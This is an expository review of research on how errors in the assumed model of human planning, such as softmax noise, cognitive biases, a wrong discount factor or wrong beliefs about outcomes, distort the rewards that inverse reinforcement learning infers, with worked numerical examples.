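Steinhardt and Evans explain why the model that best predicts a person's behaviour can be wrong about what the person wants. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. An observer who understands the goal could predict all 100, but if they are slightly wrong about how the person plans and miss two days, they get only 98. Anyone who picks the better predictor will conclude that the person likes boring work, and an assistant might then give them more of it.

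One could reasonably object that an observer who understands the goal should also predict details better, such as how the person organises the work. Steinhardt and Evans accept this, but point out that a similar expectation failed in language modelling. In linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet models that used this structure predicted the next word less well than models that treated a sentence as a simple sequence.

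In another simulation, an observer watches Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days, an observer who assumes softmax choices is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. When she finally writes it, this observer's estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started, because the observer now treats her choices on all nine days as noise. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

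Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, used simulated choices, where the true process was known, to test whether a model that predicts choices well also captures how they were made. Simulated people chose repeatedly between four options whose payoffs drifted, and neural networks learned to predict the next choice. When choices depended only on rewards, a fine-tuned language model predicted almost as well as the true process (cross-entropy of 0.39 compared with 0.36). Replacing each person's record of rewards with someone else's raised the cross-entropy of the true process by 2.07, but that of the language model by only 0.19. The language model could rely on past choices, which already reflected the rewards. Someone who judged by the language model would wrongly conclude that these people hardly cared about rewards.

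### What counts as a harmless error

In 2023, Skalse and Abate introduced a framework for working out which errors a model can tolerate. Let *g* be the person's real planner and *f* the planner that the observer assumes. If the person's true reward function is *R*\*, the observer sees the policy *g*(*R*\*) and looks for a reward function *R*<sub>h</sub> that would produce the same policy under *f*:

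$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The observer sees the whole policy, so a shortage of data can't cause errors. The model *f* is robust to this misspecification if *R*<sub>h</sub> is equivalent to *R*\* for every possible *R*\*. The definition also requires that *f* gives a reward function equivalent to *R*\* when *f* is the correct model, and that *f* can produce every policy that *g* can.

Two reward functions could count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. How much a wrong model of the person distorts the inferred reward depends heavily on which kind of equivalence the observer needs.

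| The observer's model | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies matter | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Softmax | Any, provided the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

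Suppose a person takes the best route nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the others at random. A softmax observer will correctly infer which route is best. But the person makes every mistake equally often, so the observer will also infer that all the other routes are equally bad, even if one is a minute longer and another an hour longer.

A wrong β only rescales the reward, so it doesn't change the ranking. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the person's apparent sub-optimality, judged by the observer's β, grows with the square of the mismatch in β, so small mismatches have little effect. A systematic bias, however, changes more than the scale of the reward.

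Observers can tolerate a wrong β only if they have unlimited data and leave the scale of the reward open. If they fix the penalty at −1 per step and see only a few steps, a β that is too high can make them far too confident about the goal.

The softmax model also can't safely replace the maximum causal entropy model, although the two look alike. If two corridors to the kitchen are equally short but one has two identical doors, people who follow the maximum causal entropy model choose that one two-thirds of the time. An observer who assumes softmax over optimal values with β = 0.5 will infer that this corridor is better by about 1.4 steps (ln 2 / 0.5), even though these people like both equally.

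### A discount factor that is almost right

Requiring exact equivalence treats a tiny error in the reward the same as a huge one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures how far apart two reward functions are. The measure first removes differences that never affect the ranking of policies, such as scale and potential-based shaping. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee that the inferred reward is within 0.5 of the true one is nearly worthless.

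A proof shows that none of the three standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5 if the observer assumes a different discount factor from the person's. This is true however close the two discount factors are, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

Suppose a person can walk straight home or go through a park first. The person's discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.92. From how often the person chooses the park, the observer works out that this route is better by 1. Two possible reward functions are:

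- **A:** 1 for entering the park, and 0 for every other move.
- **B:** −91 for entering the park, 100 for walking home from it, and 0 for going straight home.

Under the observer's discount factor of 0.92, A and B both fit, because B gives the park route a value of −91 + 0.92 × 100 = 1. Under the person's own discount factor of 0.9, B gives it −91 + 0.9 × 100 = −1, so going straight home is better. If A is true and the observer settles on B, anyone who later uses B with the correct discount factor will get the person's preference backwards. A smaller error in the discount factor can have the same effect if the rewards are larger, such as −1,801 and 2,000 for an observer who assumed 0.901.

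An assistant that used B with the wrong discount factor of 0.92 would still choose the park, because the two errors cancel. B is also a very strange thing to want, and an observer who favours simple reward functions would pick A. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible reward functions could remove such cases, but the observer must then be sure that the true one is still included.

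The same result provably holds for an observer who is wrong about what actions lead to, even if the error concerns only one action in one state. Suppose a card reader works half the time, and the person gets a reward of 100 when it works and −100 when it sticks. The average reward is 0, so the person is indifferent to using it. An observer who thinks the reader works 51% of the time would calculate an average of 2 from the same reward function, and so would expect the person to prefer using it. The same problem arises if the observer knows the true odds but the person is wrong about them, because people act on the odds they believe in.

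The third result is that if behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, as it does under softmax and maximum causal entropy, even small errors in the observed policy rule out any guarantee that the error in the inferred reward is below 1. At the junction, suppose one person prefers the shorter way by 0.004 and another prefers the longer way by the same amount. With β = 0.5, the first turns left 50.05% of the time and the second 49.95%. No realistic amount of data would tell them apart, although their preferences are opposite.

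Skalse and Abate agree that this is not very worrying for people who hardly care either way. But considering only reward functions with large values doesn't solve the problem, because reward shaping can make the values arbitrarily large without making the person care any more about which way they go.

### Simulating biased people

These theorems show that large errors are possible, but not how often they happen. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan looked for such errors in simulations, because researchers can't check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward unless they already have a way to find out the true reward. They simulated biased people by changing one part of the calculation that produces action values.

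| Bias | What changes in the calculation |
|---|---|
| Softmax noise | The person doesn't always pick the best action |
| Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are, or less |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem more likely than they are, or less |
| Prospect bias | Large gains and losses count for less than their full size, and losses can have extra weight |
| Extremal bias | The most intense moment counts, not the total |
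| Heavy discounting | The discount factor is too low |
| Short horizon | Rewards beyond a fixed number of steps count for nothing |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Value falls steeply at first and more slowly later |

In 20 small, randomly generated tasks, an observer who knew the person's bias exactly used Bayes' rule to infer which of 64 reward functions the person had. After 30 observed actions, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the person revealed more about their reward than a perfectly rational person did. Optimism was the most informative bias.

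A biased person's actions can reveal more about their reward function than a rational person's, because a rational person may do the same thing under several reward functions where a biased person would act differently. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four reward functions, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged in the same way unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they overtook by going off the road. From this driver, the observer learned about half of what there was to know about the reward function. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

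The benefit disappears if the observer doesn't know about the bias. When the observer treated biased people as softmax agents, the damage was much greater than any difference between one bias and another. Sometimes the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its starting probabilities.

However, a roughly correct model was often enough. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than one who assumed softmax. So did an observer who mistook a short horizon for heavy discounting.

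### The reward that a short-sighted person cannot see

One example shows how watching someone can be worse than not watching. A person walks on a small grid of slippery ice with holes to avoid. There are two rewards, one near and one far, each worth between 0 and 4. Suppose the far one is worth 4 and the near one 1. A rational person takes the long way round to the far reward, but someone who plans only four steps ahead doesn't consider it and goes to the near one.

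A rough calculation shows the size of the error if we leave out the slipping, the holes and any penalty for distance. Suppose the near reward is worth 1 and the far one 4, and the observer knows only that each is worth one of five whole numbers. The observer starts by giving each of the 25 possible pairs of values a probability of 4%. Assuming softmax with β = 1, it expects someone with the true values to choose the near reward only 4.7% of the time. After the person walks to the near reward once, the probability of the true pair falls to 0.4%. After five identical walks it is about one in 20 million, and the observer is 97% confident that the near reward is worth more. An assistant that relied on this observer would fetch the reward worth 1, whereas choosing at random without watching the person would yield 2.5 on average.

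An observer who knows how far the person plans concludes only that the near reward is worth something. The probability the observer assigns to the true pair then rises from 4% to about 5%, which is far below 97% confidence but a change in the right direction.

The harm from using a wrong model of the person depends on the task. Ignoring biases did little harm in Shah and colleagues' mazes, where most noise-free agents still reached the best square, but here the person's bias determines which reward they reach.

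### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for conditions under which a better model of the person guarantees a better estimate of the reward. They measured the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are correct. If 88% of people turn left, a model that predicts 80% has a divergence of 0.02, and one that predicts 50% has a divergence of 0.33.

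When actions vary continuously, an almost perfect model of the person can still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Suppose someone sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and the observer sees them choose exactly 1. The observer infers that they like high settings. But the person may like low settings and also have an extreme bias towards a tiny range of settings near 1. If the range is narrow enough, they will hardly ever choose a setting in it, so the observer's model is nearly right overall but wrong about the one choice the observer saw.

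This construction works for any set of observations, but only because it puts the person's quirks exactly where the observer happened to look. Hong and colleagues therefore consider it unlikely in practice. They then prove a reassuring result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Let θ\* be the numbers that define the true reward function and θ̃ the observer's estimate of them. On average over possible data,

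$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c} \times (\text{average KL divergence in the states the person visits})$$

The constant *c* is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between similar rewards. With *c* = 1, a divergence of 0.02 limits the squared error to 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. Halving the limit on the typical error requires a divergence four times smaller.

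Roughly, the condition means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. This can fail even in simple tasks, though it seems natural for a choice between chocolate and vanilla. In a grid of nine squares, Hong and colleagues found a case where going up is best if a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. The reward could then be either low or high for someone who goes up, and a small error in the model of that person could move the estimate from one to the other.

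They also prove upper limits on the divergence that shrink in proportion to the error in the assumed discount factor or in the person's assumed beliefs about what actions lead to. But these limits can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.92, they guarantee only that the divergence is below 10, which is about 30 times the divergence from predicting a 50% chance of an action whose true probability is 88%.

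The experiments were more encouraging than this figure, because in every case a small divergence went with a small error in the inferred reward. In three small grids, the observer had to infer how much simulated people valued a goal when they either underestimated how often they would slip or discounted future rewards too heavily. In Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer where simulated pilots wanted to land when they misjudged their engines or had not finished learning.

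Hong and colleagues also collected landings from 10 people, who tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these people, then tested observers whose models ranged from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the observer inferred the landing site. This is the most direct evidence that better models of real people lead to more accurate inferred rewards, but the test was fairly easy because the researchers improved the models by moving them directly towards the imitation. A psychologist who adds one bias to a model and leaves out another may not get any closer to how people really behave.

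### Why the two sets of results disagree

Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL is highly sensitive to errors in the model of the person, while Hong and colleagues conclude that more accurate models lead to more accurate inferred rewards. Each conclusion holds under the assumptions its paper makes.

The biggest difference is how much the observer already knows about the reward. Skalse and Abate mostly allow any reward function, including ones like −91 for entering a park and 100 for leaving it. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the only unknown was a single number, such as the position of a landing pad. Suppose the observer of the walk home knows that only entering the park can have a reward. Then B is impossible, and the wrong discount factor does no harm. If the park's reward came two steps later, the observer would underestimate it by only about 4% (0.9² / 0.92² = 0.957).

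Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function, so a single bad case is enough to break it. Hong and colleagues limit the average error for the person's true reward function, and assume that unlimited data would identify that function. Skalse and Abate point out that this assumption is usually false, and they also object to measuring error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing the person's preferences, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but represent opposite preferences.

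The optimistic results are probably the better guide for a narrow task with a few unknown weights, provided the model includes the person's main bias. The short-sighted walker example shows why this condition matters, since the observer had only two numbers to infer and still got them the wrong way round. The pessimistic results are harder to dismiss for a system that tries to learn everything a person values, because there are many more possible rewards.

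### What recent human data add

Studies of real people from 2025 and 2026 don't settle how large the errors usually are. For example, Kim and colleagues inferred similar rewards using models with full and limited foresight, but both results could be wrong.

To measure the error in an inferred reward, researchers need people to pursue a known reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* reports a user study in which people demonstrated tasks to a real robot arm, and measures how well the inferred reward function performed when scored by the true one. The study varied how the robot asked for demonstrations and always used maximum entropy IRL. Researchers could use the same design to test models of the person by keeping the demonstrations fixed and varying the model.

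*Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted two models to the same participant, who was choosing between options that paid off half the time. In one model, the person learns by Bayes' rule and eventually values the options correctly. In the other, the person gives more weight to results that confirm their earlier choices, so their estimates of the options' values grow further apart. Both models predict that the person will switch between options less and less often, but they imply different beliefs about what the options are worth.

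The paper proposes a way to find out which model is right. Suppose one model implies that the person values an option at 0.5, and the other implies 0.8. The researcher teaches the person about a new option that pays off 65% of the time, then asks them to choose between the old option and the new one. They should usually choose the new option if they value the old one at 0.5, and the old option if they value it at 0.8.
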